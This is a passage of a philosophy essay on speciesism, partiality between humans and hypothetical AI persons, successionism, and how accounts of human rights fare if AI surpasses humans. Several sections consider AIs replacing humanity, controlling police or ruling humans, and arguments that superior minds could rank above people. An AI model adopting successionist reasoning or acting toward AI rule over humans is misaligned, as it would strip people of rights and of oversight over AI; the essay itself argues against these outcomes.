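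A better answer for Singer is that suffering is bad for whoever suffers. Seeing this requires only the sufferer's point of view, not a cosmic one. Williams responds by asking what it would be like to take on all the suffering in the world, as an ideally impartial observer is supposed to. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Grau (2016) reports in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that Singer and Julian Savulescu both object that an impartial observer would also notice the world's happiness. Grau defends Williams by arguing that a sane and decent person who really felt all that suffering would find little consolation in the happiness.

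That may be true, but it only shows how much people can bear. A surgeon who felt all of her patients' pain couldn't operate, but their pain would still matter. Williams is right that nothing in the universe itself supports the critics of human preference. But the same is true of both racists and their opponents, and we don't usually conclude that their views are equally justified.

### The comparison with racism

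Williams argues that what he calls the human prejudice works differently from racism. Racists have seldom given "because he's white" as their whole reason. They either discriminated without giving a reason or, when asked for one, made false claims about other people's intelligence or morals. By contrast, "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further justification.

Savulescu replies that a racist could use race in the same way. The racist could admit that black people are as clever and kind as he is, and say that white people are simply more important to him. Grau objects that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, and never claimed the difference was enough to clear us of prejudice. But this concedes the point that matters in Savulescu's reply, which is that the difference alone doesn't clear us. A reason may seem to need no further support because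 it is basic, or because nobody has examined it.

Williams has another argument, which is his best reason for thinking that speciesism isn't like racism. It works well for animals but is weaker when the other species can talk. He argues that the only moral question we can have about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't discuss it with us. A white man who thinks the only question about women or black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. Otto can join the discussion too. Williams anticipated this problem, and wrote that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

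It helps to separate two things that racists do. They favour their own group when interests conflict, and they deny other people any standing at all. Consider three ways of treating Otto:

- You save Ruth first, and go back for Otto if there is time.
- You find Otto alone in the building and leave him there because he is a machine.
- You keep Otto as unpaid labour and delete him when a better model comes out.

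You are favouring your own in a conflict only in the first case. In the other two, you are treating Otto's interests as if they counted for little or nothing. The racism comparison is a decisive objection to those two, and nothing Williams says about loyalty excuses them.

Unfortunately, the distinction doesn't completely clear the first case. If a man chose between two strangers in a fire by their race, we would think badly of him even if he sincerely believed in equal rights and went back for the other one. (Whether speciesists also tend to be racists is a question for psychologists, and the answer wouldn't settle whether the two preferences are equally wrong.)

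Williams notices that many people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Few of us object when speakers of a small language ask their children to marry someone who speaks it, but we would worry more if the ruling class of an empire made the same request. He doesn't explain why, but power seems to have a lot to do with whether group loyalty is acceptable. Humans currently own and run every AI, so if Otto existed today, "humans first" would be the slogan of the ruling group. If AIs became far more powerful than we are, as successionists expect, the same slogan would be much easier to defend.

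### The comparison with family

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery compares loyalty to humanity with love of family. She wouldn't agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, though she doesn't claim that her relatives have more value than anyone else. She feels the same way about her species.

Almost everybody accepts some partiality of this kind. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, give the example of a pier with two strangers drowning on one side and your brother on the other. You would normally have to save the two, but it seems permissible to save your brother instead. It would not be permissible to save one stranger over two others only because he shared your race or sex.

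So partiality needs a valuable relationship. That's easy to find in a family, where people brought each other up and sat by each other's hospital beds. You have done none of this with Ruth, and you share no more of your life with her than with Otto. Pugh and colleagues suggest that you and she still share a history, because humans developed their capacities together over many thousands of years, without any other species taking part.

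This suggestion is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out racism as firmly as they would like, since an ethnic group has a history too. It also won't always exclude AI. If Otto's makers trained him on centuries of human writing, he would have some claim to have inherited our culture, though not our biology.

Even if shared history gives you a reason to save Ruth, Pugh and colleagues think it is a weak one. It applies only after you have done what you owe to every person, human or not. They would have you save Otto rather than a permanently unconscious human, though their own example uses a benevolent extraterrestrial in his place. They find it plausible that you may save a human person over an equally capable alien, but loyalty this weak seems to be little more than a tie-breaker. Suppose that being human adds 10% to the weight of Ruth's life. You may then save her instead of Otto, at 1.1 against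 1, but not instead of Otto and his brother, at 1.1 against 2.

The family comparison has two other limits. Love of family doesn't permit you to do just anything to outsiders. You may pay for your sister's kidney operation when you could have paid for a stranger's, but you may not take the stranger's kidney. Similarly, loyalty to humans might let you save Ruth but couldn't justify enslaving Otto. Relationships also don't always favour humans. If Otto had been a widow's closest companion for twenty years, she could use Panickssery's comparison to justify saving him and leaving Ruth, a stranger, in the fire.

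The essayist who divided successionism into control and experiential kinds argues for more than a tie-breaker. He recommends "a certain territoriality", which lets you and your lineage go on living and holding power even if somebody proves that another arrangement would be better. In his view, you may have goals without justifying them in objective terms. This seems at least partly right, because people's permission to live shouldn't depend on winning a philosophical argument.

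One reader objected that everyone could claim the same permission. The founders of AI companies could ignore all criticism and protect their own goals, and an AI could be territorial about the whole universe. This is a serious problem if territoriality means taking whatever you can hold, because a superintelligence could hold more than we could. The problem is less serious if territoriality means that everyone may defend what they have and nobody may seize the rest. But that rule is impartial, so AIs with lives of their own could appeal to it too. Its defenders would also need to explain why humans, who have everything now, are entitled to keep all of it.

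### Do we favour humans, or persons?

Kagan thinks much of this argument rests on a mistake about what people believe. *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, an Oxford blog post about one of his lectures, gives the example of Superman, who comes from Krypton and belongs to another species. Nobody thinks he matters less because of it. Kagan concludes that most of us care specially about persons, whatever their species. If so, most of us should be indifferent between Ruth and Otto.

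To cover humans with severe impairments, Kagan extends the view to anyone who *could have been* a person, and calls the extended view modal personism. On this view, a woman whose brain injury at birth prevented her from becoming self-aware counts for more than a pig, because she could have been a person and the pig could not. Kagan isn't confident that the view is right, but he thinks it deserves a hearing. Jeff McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, objects that it would cover very few beings if it left out those who could still become persons, and that including them would have implausible implications for abortion and for some animals.

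AI makes that second problem worse. If the potential to become a person raises a being's status, then a simple program that engineers could one day upgrade into someone like Otto might already count for more than a pig.

Some evidence also goes against Kagan's claim about what most people believe. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* reports studies in which people gave humans more moral protection than animals, even when the animals had higher cognitive capacities and even when the humans could no longer suffer. This looks like concern for the species. But the studies compared humans with animals, so they don't show how much protection people would give an AI with the mind of an adult. Smolkin, in *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, also objects to the type of argument Kagan uses to argue that most people aren't speciesists.

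Superman is not a fair test either, because he grew up on a farm in Kansas, looks like a film star and spends his time rescuing people. Williams imagines aliens who are just as kind, but whose faces seem to be seething with worms, and who want to live closely with us. If we hesitate to live with them, we may like Superman because he seems human.

Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half of the people on Earth had silicon bodies and had never known it. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that "human" means something different in our moral thinking than it does in biology. People had the idea of a fellow human being long before anyone had heard of chromosomes, and that idea has a great deal of moral content. For example, we don't eat our dead, even though a corpse has no capacities for us to respect.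 The people with silicon bodies would still be human in this older sense.

This is a good reply to the charge that species is an arbitrary line, but it requires giving up the biological line. If my neighbour is human because of the life we share rather than her cells, then an AI who grew up among us might become human in the same way. Otto, with his friends and his unfinished novel, may already be close to being human in this sense.

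Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, reaches a related position by rooting morality in a form of life, meaning the way creatures like us live together. Human babies need years of care, and people fall ill, break promises, grow old and depend on each other throughout their lives. Without all that, it is hard to see what purpose mercy or gratitude would serve. On this view, it is odd to call an AI our moral superior when it has never needed anyone or had anything to lose. Successionists who look forward to AIs better than us should have to say what those AIs would be better at.

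Vallor's approach works better as a reply to claims of moral superiority than as a reason to save Ruth. Where morality comes from doesn't limit whom it covers, just as arithmetic may have started with people counting sheep but also works for stars. And if Otto can grieve for his friends, he has something to lose and already shares part of our form of life.

### When the building holds everyone

If one room instead held all 8 billion humans and the other held 8 billion AI minds, each as capable as Ruth or Otto, the proportions would be the same. So if you may save Ruth because she is one of us, you may presumably save all of us for the same reason.

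But a whole kind of being will disappear. *The Speciesism Debate* (2019) points out that conservationists often protect animals because of the population they belong to, which suggests that group membership sometimes matters morally. New Zealand kills stoats to protect the kākāpō, a rare flightless parrot, although a stoat presumably wants to live as much as a parrot does. This is a reason to preserve any rare and valuable kind of being, however, so it also applies to the AIs in the other room, and it would give benevolent AIs a reason to look after us.

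The two rooms are a poor model of succession, however, because in most versions of succession the AIs aren't in danger. They or their admirers want the space that humans occupy. You don't need to prefer humans to side with them in that case. Equal consideration already favours them, because a human's interest in staying alive outweighs an AI's interest in having more room. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about his alien invaders in *Should The Future Be Human?* when he asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. It would be very strange to call that racist, since an observer with no loyalty to either side could have seen that the colonists were in the wrong.

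Williams constructs a harder case, in which the aliens are reasonable and benevolent, and have had much more success than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices, along with as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, and he thinks people who reject speciesism will have to collaborate on principle.

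Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that our prejudices can't be reformed and that things will never improve in this part of the universe until they remove us. The collaborators may hesitate, but Williams argues that by their own standards they can't be sure their reluctance isn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left to ask them.

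According to Grau, Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. If a fair-minded and far-sighted judge found no other way to avoid much greater misery and injustice, Singer says, we should overcome our tribal instincts and agree to go. He adds that the idea of a judge ever deciding this is far-fetched. Savulescu answers less directly. He thinks self-interest could justify resisting, which Grau considers a change of subject, since Williams asked whether *morality* could. But Savulescu also says we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

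Williams's dilemma is real for people who judge everything by total welfare. If an AI world had 15 times as much welfare as ours, they would have to give every human life more than 15 times its normal weight to prefer our world. Nobody who thinks of partiality as a tie-breaker could accept that. But you can reject speciesism without adding up welfare. If it is wrong to kill innocent people to improve the neighbourhood, it is wrong whether or not those people are human, and a resister can say so without asking anyone to favour humans. Nobody could check Singer's condition that we are beyond reform, either, because we would have to take the word of aliens who want us gone.

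Loyalty to humanity matters more as a reason when nobody breaks any rules. Under Shiller's plan for voluntary extinction, no one can complain of murder or theft. A couple who want to have a human child anyway may have no better reason than wanting humanity to go on. An impartial judge might find that reason weak, but people don't usually need a judge's approval to start a family. A weak reason is enough, since Shiller himself doesn't claim that they would have a duty to stop having children.

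## Do human rights depend on humans being special?

Human rights seem to give humans legal preference over other beings. If a being's species has no moral weight, as Singer and Shiller believe, these rights may seem unjustified. Whether they are depends on why humans have them, which the governments that proclaimed them in 1948 chose not to explain.

### What the Universal Declaration leaves open

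The preamble to the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) recognises the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of "all members of the human family". Article 1 adds that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights", are "endowed with reason and conscience", and should treat one another like brothers. "Inherent" implies that governments do not grant this dignity and so cannot take it away, but neither passage explains where the dignity comes from.

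The words about reason and conscience make more sense as an introduction to what follows: we can expect people to treat each other like brothers because most of them can think and can tell right from wrong. The word "born" makes it hard to read them as the explanation for our rights. A newborn can't reason and has no conscience yet, so if rights rested on those capacities, nobody would be born with any.

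The delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deliberately left out an explanation of why people have rights. According to the United Nations, the drafting committee finished its work in May 1948, and member states proposed many amendments before the vote that December. Brazil's delegates wanted Article 1 to state that God had created humans in his image. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, pointed out that his country made up a large part of humanity and had its own traditions, and Brazil withdrew the amendment. The delegates also cut "by nature" from the phrase about reason and conscience. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to repeat a remark from that period that everybody agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked why.

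In *Simply in Virtue of Being Human*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2008) gives a reason to think this was more than a diplomatic trick. He argues that agreeing on rights without agreeing on the reasons for them is so useful that it is part of the justification for having rights at all. People often have to decide how to treat someone long before they have settled their deepest disagreements. For example, a Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist on a hospital ethics committee can agree that a patient has a right to refuse surgery, even if they disagree about why.

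Leaving the basis of human rights unsettled works only while people agree about who has them. AI could end that agreement by producing minds that some people regard as family and others as property. People who disagree about that will have to ask why anyone has rights.

### All humans, or only humans?

Gardner takes the phrase "simply in virtue of being human" from the philosopher James Griffin and asks what it means. It could mean that being human is enough to give you a right, or that only humans can have the right. On the second reading, the list of human rights becomes oddly short. The right not to be tortured may drop off it, because if animals have any rights, they have that one. The right to a fair trial may drop off too, because corporations also have it. Gardner asks whether the first reading would be enough.

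For nearly everything people want from human rights, it would be enough that all humans have them, even if other beings had them too. A prisoner needs every human to have a right not to be tortured, but it doesn't help her if dogs lack that right. Human defendants kept their right to a fair trial when courts extended it to companies. A person can therefore give up human exceptionalism, which is a claim about what only humans have, and still believe in human rights.

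To explain why all humans have human rights, Gardner distinguishes the condition for holding a right from the reason for it. In many countries, people can vote once they turn 18. Turning 18 is the condition, and the reason is presumably the good judgment that most people have developed by then. Some 17-year-olds have better judgment than some 40-year-olds, but lawmakers can accept a rule that only roughly matches the reason for it.

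If people have a moral right only because they can suffer, then every being that can suffer has that right, and no other being does, regardless of the law. So anyone who bases human rights on a trait other than being human has to check that every human has that trait, and should be ready to find it in other beings.

### God's image and human greatness

The Catholic Church still teaches the oldest account, the one Brazil proposed. *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the rights of industrial workers.

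The Vatican had set out the doctrine in two earlier documents. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) teaches that every person has dignity because God creates, wills and loves that person, so nobody can lose it through illness or even crime. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), which deals with AI, adds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements. By this reasoning, a machine that outdid us at everything would not affect our dignity.

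The doctrine that humans are made in God's image doesn't depend on humans being unique either. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, thought that this image lay mainly in the intellect and concluded that angels, whose intellects are better, are in most respects more like God than we are. But he never suggested that this entitled them to the Earth. The doctrine's main limitation is that it gives people who don't believe in God, including many successionists, no reason to respect human rights.

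George Kateb, a political theorist at Princeton, gives a secular account of dignity in *Human Dignity* (2011). He distinguishes the equal *status* of individual people from the *stature* of the human species. He argues that humanity has partly broken free of nature, and that its languages, arts, sciences and forms of government put it above every other species. He adds that only humans can look after the rest of nature. Kateb thinks we need the idea of dignity because a government could degrade people without causing them any pain, so suffering doesn't explain everything that is wrong with oppression.

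Kateb's account is the most vulnerable to AI because stature is comparative. Toolmaking by crows doesn't threaten it, since a hooked twig is a far smaller achievement than a cathedral. But AIs that wrote better symphonies, discovered deeper theories and took better care of the rainforests would have greater stature than humans by Kateb's own measure. His case for equal status among humans might survive, but without one of its two supports.

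It was also never clear how humanity's stature protects individuals. Mozart's operas are a good reason to admire the species, but they don't obviously explain why it is wrong to torture someone with no musical talent. Kateb answers that everyone shares in humanity's potential. This is a generous idea, but it makes that person's safety depend on other people's talents.

### Griffin's account: choosing a life

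Griffin gives the most detailed secular account in *On Human Rights* (2008). He thinks that human rights protect what makes us persons, which he calls normative agency, meaning the ability to decide what a good life would be and then try to live it. Suppose Anna, who is 45, wants to leave her office job and become a potter. She needs three things:

- *Autonomy*: she makes the decision herself, without anyone brainwashing or bullying her into it.
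- *Minimum provision*: she has enough education, food and money to make the choice a real one.
- *Liberty*: nobody stops her.

Griffin derives the main human rights from these. For example, freedom of religion protects Anna's choice of what to live for, and a right to basic education gives her the means to choose. He adds "practicalities", facts about human nature and society that help determine exactly where a right begins and ends. He also allows trade-offs, so a small loss of liberty for Anna may be acceptable if it prevents a much greater loss of agency for someone else.

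This account handles AI well. Otto, the AI novelist from the burning building, has chosen a life and is pursuing it, so he would have much the same claims as Anna, and she would lose none of hers. She would also keep them if another AI could weigh up a million careers in a second, because the right exists to protect her choice, and that choice would still be hers.

The account does much worse with Anna's two-week-old grandson, Tom, and her mother, Rose, who has advanced dementia. Neither can form an idea of a good life. Griffin accepts that infants, people with advanced dementia and people with the most severe mental disabilities therefore don't have human rights. On his view, we still have weighty obligations to Tom and Rose, and cruelty to either would be terribly wrong.

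That reply makes the conclusion less shocking, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is right. It is odd that torturing Anna would violate a human right and torturing Tom would not, especially as we usually think torturing a baby is worse. The loss of rights could also matter in practice. If a care home is short of money, rights stop the manager from weighing Rose's care against new carpets. Griffin's conclusion also contradicts the Declaration, which says that humans are *born* with rights and that all children should have the same social protection.

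*The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) attacks the same restriction by considering people whose bodies don't work. A woman with total paralysis may know exactly how she wants to live but be unable to act on it. If only functioning agents have human rights, hers are in doubt when she needs them most. The paper calls for a less demanding condition for having human rights.

We could relax the condition in several ways, but each lets in too few humans or more beings than Griffin wanted. Counting *past* agency would include Rose but not Tom, while counting *potential* agency would include Tom but probably not Rose. Like Kagan's modal personism, counting potential agency might also let in embryos and upgradable programs. Adding further grounds for rights, such as our vulnerability and our need for other people, would include the whole family, but many animals are vulnerable and sociable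 too.

I think the last option is the best, because nothing bad happens to Tom or Rose if a chimpanzee turns out to have rights. But it means giving up the idea that human rights protect something distinctively human.

### Two attempts to include everyone

S. Matthew Liao, a philosopher at New York University, tries to include Tom and Rose without relying on species. In "The Basis of Human Moral Status" (2010), he argues that a being has rights if it has the *genetic basis* for moral agency, meaning the genes that normally build a brain capable of acting for moral reasons. Tom and Rose both have those genes. Liao distinguishes this from potential, since Rose has the genes now even if she has no chance of recovering.

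Liao treats these genes as sufficient for having rights, but not necessary. Another species could have the genes, and an AI without genes could qualify in some other way. The argument is weakest when agency never develops. We care about the genes because they normally produce agency, so it is hard to see why they should matter when they don't.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher also at New York University, asks in *One Another's Equals* (2017) how people can be equal when they differ so much in everything we admire. He borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of a range property. A village a mile inside the French border is just as much in France as Paris is. In the same way, people reason, love and make moral choices to very different degrees, but everyone within the range is equally a person. For people with profound disabilities, Waldron appeals to the life they would have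 had without illness or injury.

The idea of a range explains how a brilliant AI and an average human could be equals, since both would fall within it. But Waldron also believes that humans rank above other animals, and someone could use the same idea to define a higher range that excludes us.

### Rights without a special trait

In *The Idea of Human Rights* (2009), the political theorist Charles Beitz thinks we should start with how governments, courts and campaigners use human rights, not with a search for a deep foundation. They use human rights to protect people's urgent interests, such as safety and food, against the usual dangers of living under a modern state. When a government fails to protect those interests, outsiders have a reason to act. On this account, people need to have urgent interests, but they don't need to be unique or superior.

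Richard Rorty went further in "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality" (1993). He began with reports from the war in Bosnia, where Serb killers did not think they were violating human rights, because they did not regard their Muslim victims as fully human. Rorty thought a theory about what all humans have in common would not have stopped them, and that sad stories work better because they help people imagine being the despised stranger, or being her mother. On this view, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* did more to end slavery than any treatise on human nature.

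Neither account relies on a trait that a successionist could attack, but both are vulnerable in another way. Beitz's practice exists because states and voters maintain it, and they could stop. Rorty admitted that people dislike his view because it leaves the weak waiting for the strong to notice them. The strong are human today, but if AIs became far more powerful than we are, our safety would, on his view, depend on whether they were moved by stories about us.

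The table shows how each account fares if no human trait is unique, and if AI exceeds us in whatever the account relies on.

| Account | Why humans have rights | Does it survive if no human trait is unique? | Does it survive if AI exceeds us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| God's image | God creates and loves each person | Yes | Yes, because God's love is not a prize for ability |
| Kateb | Individuals are equal, and the species has the greatest stature | Only the equality does | Only the equality does |
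| Griffin | We can choose and pursue a good life | Yes, but other agents have similar rights | Yes, if more agency brings no higher rank |
| Liao | We have the genetic basis for moral agency | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Waldron | We fall within the range of persons | Yes for equality among humans, but not for ranking above animals | Yes, if there is no higher range |
| Beitz | We have urgent interests that states threaten | Yes | Yes, while someone keeps the practice going |
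| Rorty | People have learned to sympathise with strangers | Yes | Yes, while the powerful sympathise with us |

Only Kateb's account requires humans to be the greatest beings in existence, and half of it could stand without that claim. So it's a mistake to argue that because humans are not special, human rights have no basis. However, several accounts do require that there be no rank above persons, and all the accounts need someone with power to respect the rights.

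### Does human superiority protect the weak?

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks that tying human rights to our superiority over animals weakens them. He makes this case at length in "Human Rights without Human Supremacism" (2018). In *Rethinking Human Rights for a More-Than-Human World* (2024), he argues that defenders of animals and nature may have to change how people see humanity before they can change how people see everything else.

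Part of his objection is that human rights don't need to be based on human superiority. Hunger, pain, captivity and loneliness are bad for Anna because she is a vulnerable creature with a life of her own, not because she is cleverer than a pig. Basing dignity on the abilities that set us apart from animals would also give the weakest claim to people like Tom and Rose, who most need protection.

He also thinks belief in human superiority backfires. In a New Statesman article, excerpted in *On Kymlicka on Human Supremacism* (2019), he claims that people who place humans further above animals are more inclined to see immigrants, women and racial minorities as less than human. He adds that experiments show the belief is a cause of this dehumanisation. He argues that once people rank living things by worth, they find it easier to rank other people lower.

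The best-known experiment, by the Canadian psychologists Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson (2010), supports him, but the effect depended on how the comparison was framed. Students who read that animals are similar to humans then saw immigrants as more human. Reading that humans are similar to animals did not have the same effect. The benefit seems to have come from raising the status of animals, so the result doesn't help successionists who call people "dumb apes". The experiment measured students' attitudes soon after they read a short text, so it can't show how a society would behave if it gave up human exceptionalism.

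Defenders of exceptionalism can fairly reply that Rorty's Serb killers needed to believe that their victims were human and that being human was enough to make killing them wrong, rather than that humans are nothing special. On this view, the harm comes from ranking some humans below others, and the remedy is to give every human the highest rank. Waldron has argued that the modern idea of dignity arose in roughly this way, as societies gradually extended to everybody the high rank once held by nobles and bishops.

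Defenders of this reply still have to explain why Tom and Rose belong on the top rung. The philosopher David Hershenov (2016) argues that creatures of our kind can enjoy greater goods than any other living thing, and so have more to lose. Health is necessary for those goods, so even a human with no working mind has an interest in healthy development. Dementia is a disaster for Rose because it has cut her off from the life that suits a human being. A mouse that understands just as little isn't missing anything, because a healthy mouse understands no more than that.

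This is the strongest answer to Kymlicka, because it protects the people he accuses exceptionalists of leaving out. It also matches how we feel about Rose, since we grieve for her in a way that we don't grieve for a mouse.

But relying on this argument is dangerous if AI keeps improving. Hershenov ranks humans above other living things because our lives can be so good and we can lose so much. If artificial minds could enjoy far greater goods than ours, the same reasoning would rank them above every human, healthy or not. A defender could reuse Williams's point about smarter aliens and say that reaching *our* level is enough for full protection. That would keep Anna, Tom and Rose safe, but it bases protection on a threshold instead of superiority, so Kymlicka's opponents would no longer need humans to rank first.

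### Could anyone rank above a person?

People worried about beings that might rank above humans before they worried about AI. In 2002 the American lawyers George Annas and Lori Andrews, with their colleague Rosario Isasi, called for a treaty against genetic changes that parents could pass on to their children. They feared that such changes would create a new species, the posthumans, who might see ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. They also feared that ordinary people might expect this and attack the posthumans first.

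Nick Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005). He pointed out that "dignity" can mean the basic respect we owe to everyone with full moral status, or a kind of excellence, like the composure of someone who bears a misfortune well. Posthumans could have more of this excellence than we do, but it wouldn't follow that we owed them more basic respect. Bostrom thinks our dignity depends on what we are and what we could become, not on how we came to exist, so posthumans can have full dignity without reducing ours.

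He also answered the fear that enhanced people would enslave everyone else. Societies already contain people of very different strength, health and intelligence, he argued, and the gifted don't usually enslave the rest. That is reassuring about modest enhancement. But gifted people live under the same laws as everyone else, can't overpower the police, and need farmers, nurses and plumbers. Superintelligent AIs might need none of these people and might control the police, so the comparison is much weaker evidence about them.

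In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan questioned whether a moral status above that of persons makes sense. He argued that personhood is a threshold. Once a being can respond to reasons and hold others to account, it is a person, and greater ability doesn't make it more of one. We already think this way about each other, which is why a surgeon's brilliance doesn't entitle her to take her gardener's organs. Buchanan found it hard to say what new ability could give a being a higher status instead of making it a more gifted person.

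Our failure to imagine a moral status above personhood may show only that we are below it, just as a dog has no idea what personhood is. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, similarly argued that moral status seems to rise from stones to creatures that feel, and from them to persons, so it would be a suspicious coincidence if it stopped rising at exactly our level. He took this as a reason not to create beings with higher status, because they might be entitled to sacrifice us in an emergency.

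Agar's pattern has only two steps, and the second is special because persons can make claims on each other and demand reasons, which no stone or dog can do. If an AI wanted to use Anna for spare parts, she could ask it to justify itself, and its greater intelligence would not be a justification. A higher rank may still be possible, but anyone who wants to override human rights on these grounds would need to say what that rank consists of and why it cancels the protection that persons already have. Schwitzgebel suggests that superhuman friendship or reasoning might raise a being's standing, which offers a candidate for what the rank consists of but doesn't explain why it would cancel that protection.

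Buchanan thought a more realistic danger was that greatly enhanced people might build an economy and political system too complicated for anyone else to take part in. They could then restrict ordinary people's rights, as we restrict children's, without believing that ordinary people mattered less. An eight-year-old has the same moral status as her parents, but she can't vote, sign a lease or decide to skip school. If AIs came to see us that way, they could sincerely accept that all humans are equal in dignity and still make every important decision for us.

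## What do human rights say about replacing people or placing them under AI rule?

Adults living under AI rule would have lost a human right, however kindly the AIs treated them. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right to take part in governing their country, and being governed well by someone else doesn't satisfy it. Other ways of making room for AI would breach other rights, though one might breach none.

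The Declaration isn't a binding treaty, but in 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two treaties that turned most of it into law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the rights to life and to vote, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes the rights to work and to food. Most countries have joined both, but of the two that lead in AI, the United States has ratified only the first and China only the second.

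| How humanity gives way | Main rights at stake in the covenants | Is there a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Life | Yes |
| Forced sterilisation | Founding a family; freedom from cruel treatment | Yes |
| Loss of livelihood to AI competitors | Work; an adequate standard of living; a people's means of subsistence | Yes, if governments could provide for people and don't |
| Transformation into digital minds | Life; no medical experiments without free consent; recognition as a person before the law | Yes, if anyone is forced; otherwise unclear |
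| Choosing to have no children | Founding a family | No, if everyone is free to choose |
| Rule by AI | Taking part in public affairs; self-determination | Yes, if people can't remove the AI |

### Killing, sterilisation and the Genocide Convention

The covenant on civil and political rights forbids arbitrary killing, and governments may not suspend that rule even in an emergency. But the covenant binds governments, not companies or machines, so an AI that killed everyone would not be breaking it, though a government that let a company build the AI might be. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the group of experts who monitor the covenant, wrote that governments must also protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private bodies. People who run AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so a government could hardly call that threat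 unforeseeable.

Forced sterilisation would breach the right to found a family, even if someone did it secretly and painlessly with an engineered virus. A person who worried only about early deaths might see little wrong with it, because everyone could still live to old age.

The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers both methods. It defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part:

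- killing members of the group
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm
- imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically
- imposing measures meant to prevent births
- forcibly moving its children to another group

However, the convention protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and humanity is none of these. Killing all humans would destroy every protected group, but the convention also requires an intent to destroy a group "as such". No court has had to decide whether someone who wanted to kill all humans would meet that requirement. A defendant could argue that he never targeted Danes, for example, as Danes, and a prosecutor could answer that he still meant to destroy them, whatever his reason.

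Crimes against humanity would be easier to prosecute than genocide. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, lists extermination and enforced sterilisation among these crimes and protects any civilian population. But neither the United States nor China has joined the court, and it can try only human beings. Since no judges would be left after a successful extermination, the law is useful only beforehand. The Genocide Convention helps here because it also punishes attempts, conspiracy, and direct and public incitement. These offences don't include arguing in a podcast that humanity should one day come to a peaceful end.

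### Losing a livelihood, or a body

Competition is harder to judge. If AI-run firms can pay more for land and electricity than farmers can, each sale may be lawful, and nobody has a right to be protected from a better competitor, just as hand-loom weavers had no right to stop the power loom. But the economic covenant gives everyone a right to adequate food, clothing and housing, and it requires each government to work towards this "to the maximum of its available resources". If AI made the world as rich as its admirers expect, no government could claim that it lacked the resources. Both covenants also forbid depriving a people of its own means of subsistence. So in Andrew Critch's forecast, where farming and healthcare shrink while industries that serve machines grow, governments that let people go hungry would be in breach even if no company had attacked anyone. However, the United States,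 home to most of the leading AI companies, never ratified the economic covenant.

Turning people into digital minds raises a different problem. Suppose a clinic scans a woman's brain, destroying it in the process, and a digital copy wakes up with her memories. Philosophers disagree about whether she would survive as the copy or whether the clinic would have killed her. Her consent matters a great deal, but the covenant refers to *free* consent, and hers isn't very free if people who stay biological can no longer earn a living.

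She also risks losing her rights in the process. The covenant gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law, but its drafters were thinking only of human beings. Unless legislators had already settled whether software with her memories is legally a person, the clinic might claim to own it.

In 2002, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, that would have restricted some changes to the species even with consent. Countries that joined would have outlawed starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one carrying inheritable genetic changes. Annas and his colleagues described such changes as a new sort of crime against humanity, because they thought human rights depended on everyone belonging to one species. They also argued that no scientist, company or country had the right to alter the species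 alone, and that the decision belonged to a body representing everyone on the planet.

Their argument about who should decide is better than their argument about the species. Human rights can survive the arrival of other beings with rights, and it's odd to describe parents who remove a gene for Huntington's disease as committing a crime against humanity. But it does seem wrong for one laboratory to make a change that would affect everyone and that nobody could undo. That objection applies at least as strongly to AI, which the proposed treaty would not have covered, since a company can build a successor to humanity without altering embryos. Governments never adopted the treaty. The UN General Assembly passed a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding and many countries voted against it.

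### If everyone agreed

The right to found a family doesn't oblige anyone to have one. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without violating anyone's rights. Derek Shiller's plan for humanity to end gently depends on something like this.

Human rights protect persons, and the species isn't a person. We wouldn't wrong the people who would otherwise have been born, because a child who is never conceived never has a complaint.

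In 1997 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a declaration that present generations should strive for the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". This is the nearest thing to a rule against voluntary extinction, but it isn't binding, and the responsibility it describes has no matching right. There may still be good reasons to keep humanity going, such as the value that Johann Frick and Samuel Scheffler see in its survival, but they don't concern anybody's rights.

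Voluntary extinction would have to be voluntary for everyone, though. A government would breach human rights if it closed its maternity wards to encourage the transition or taxed parents into poverty. The last generation would also need care in old age, when the Declaration entitles people to security. Capable machines could perhaps provide that care.
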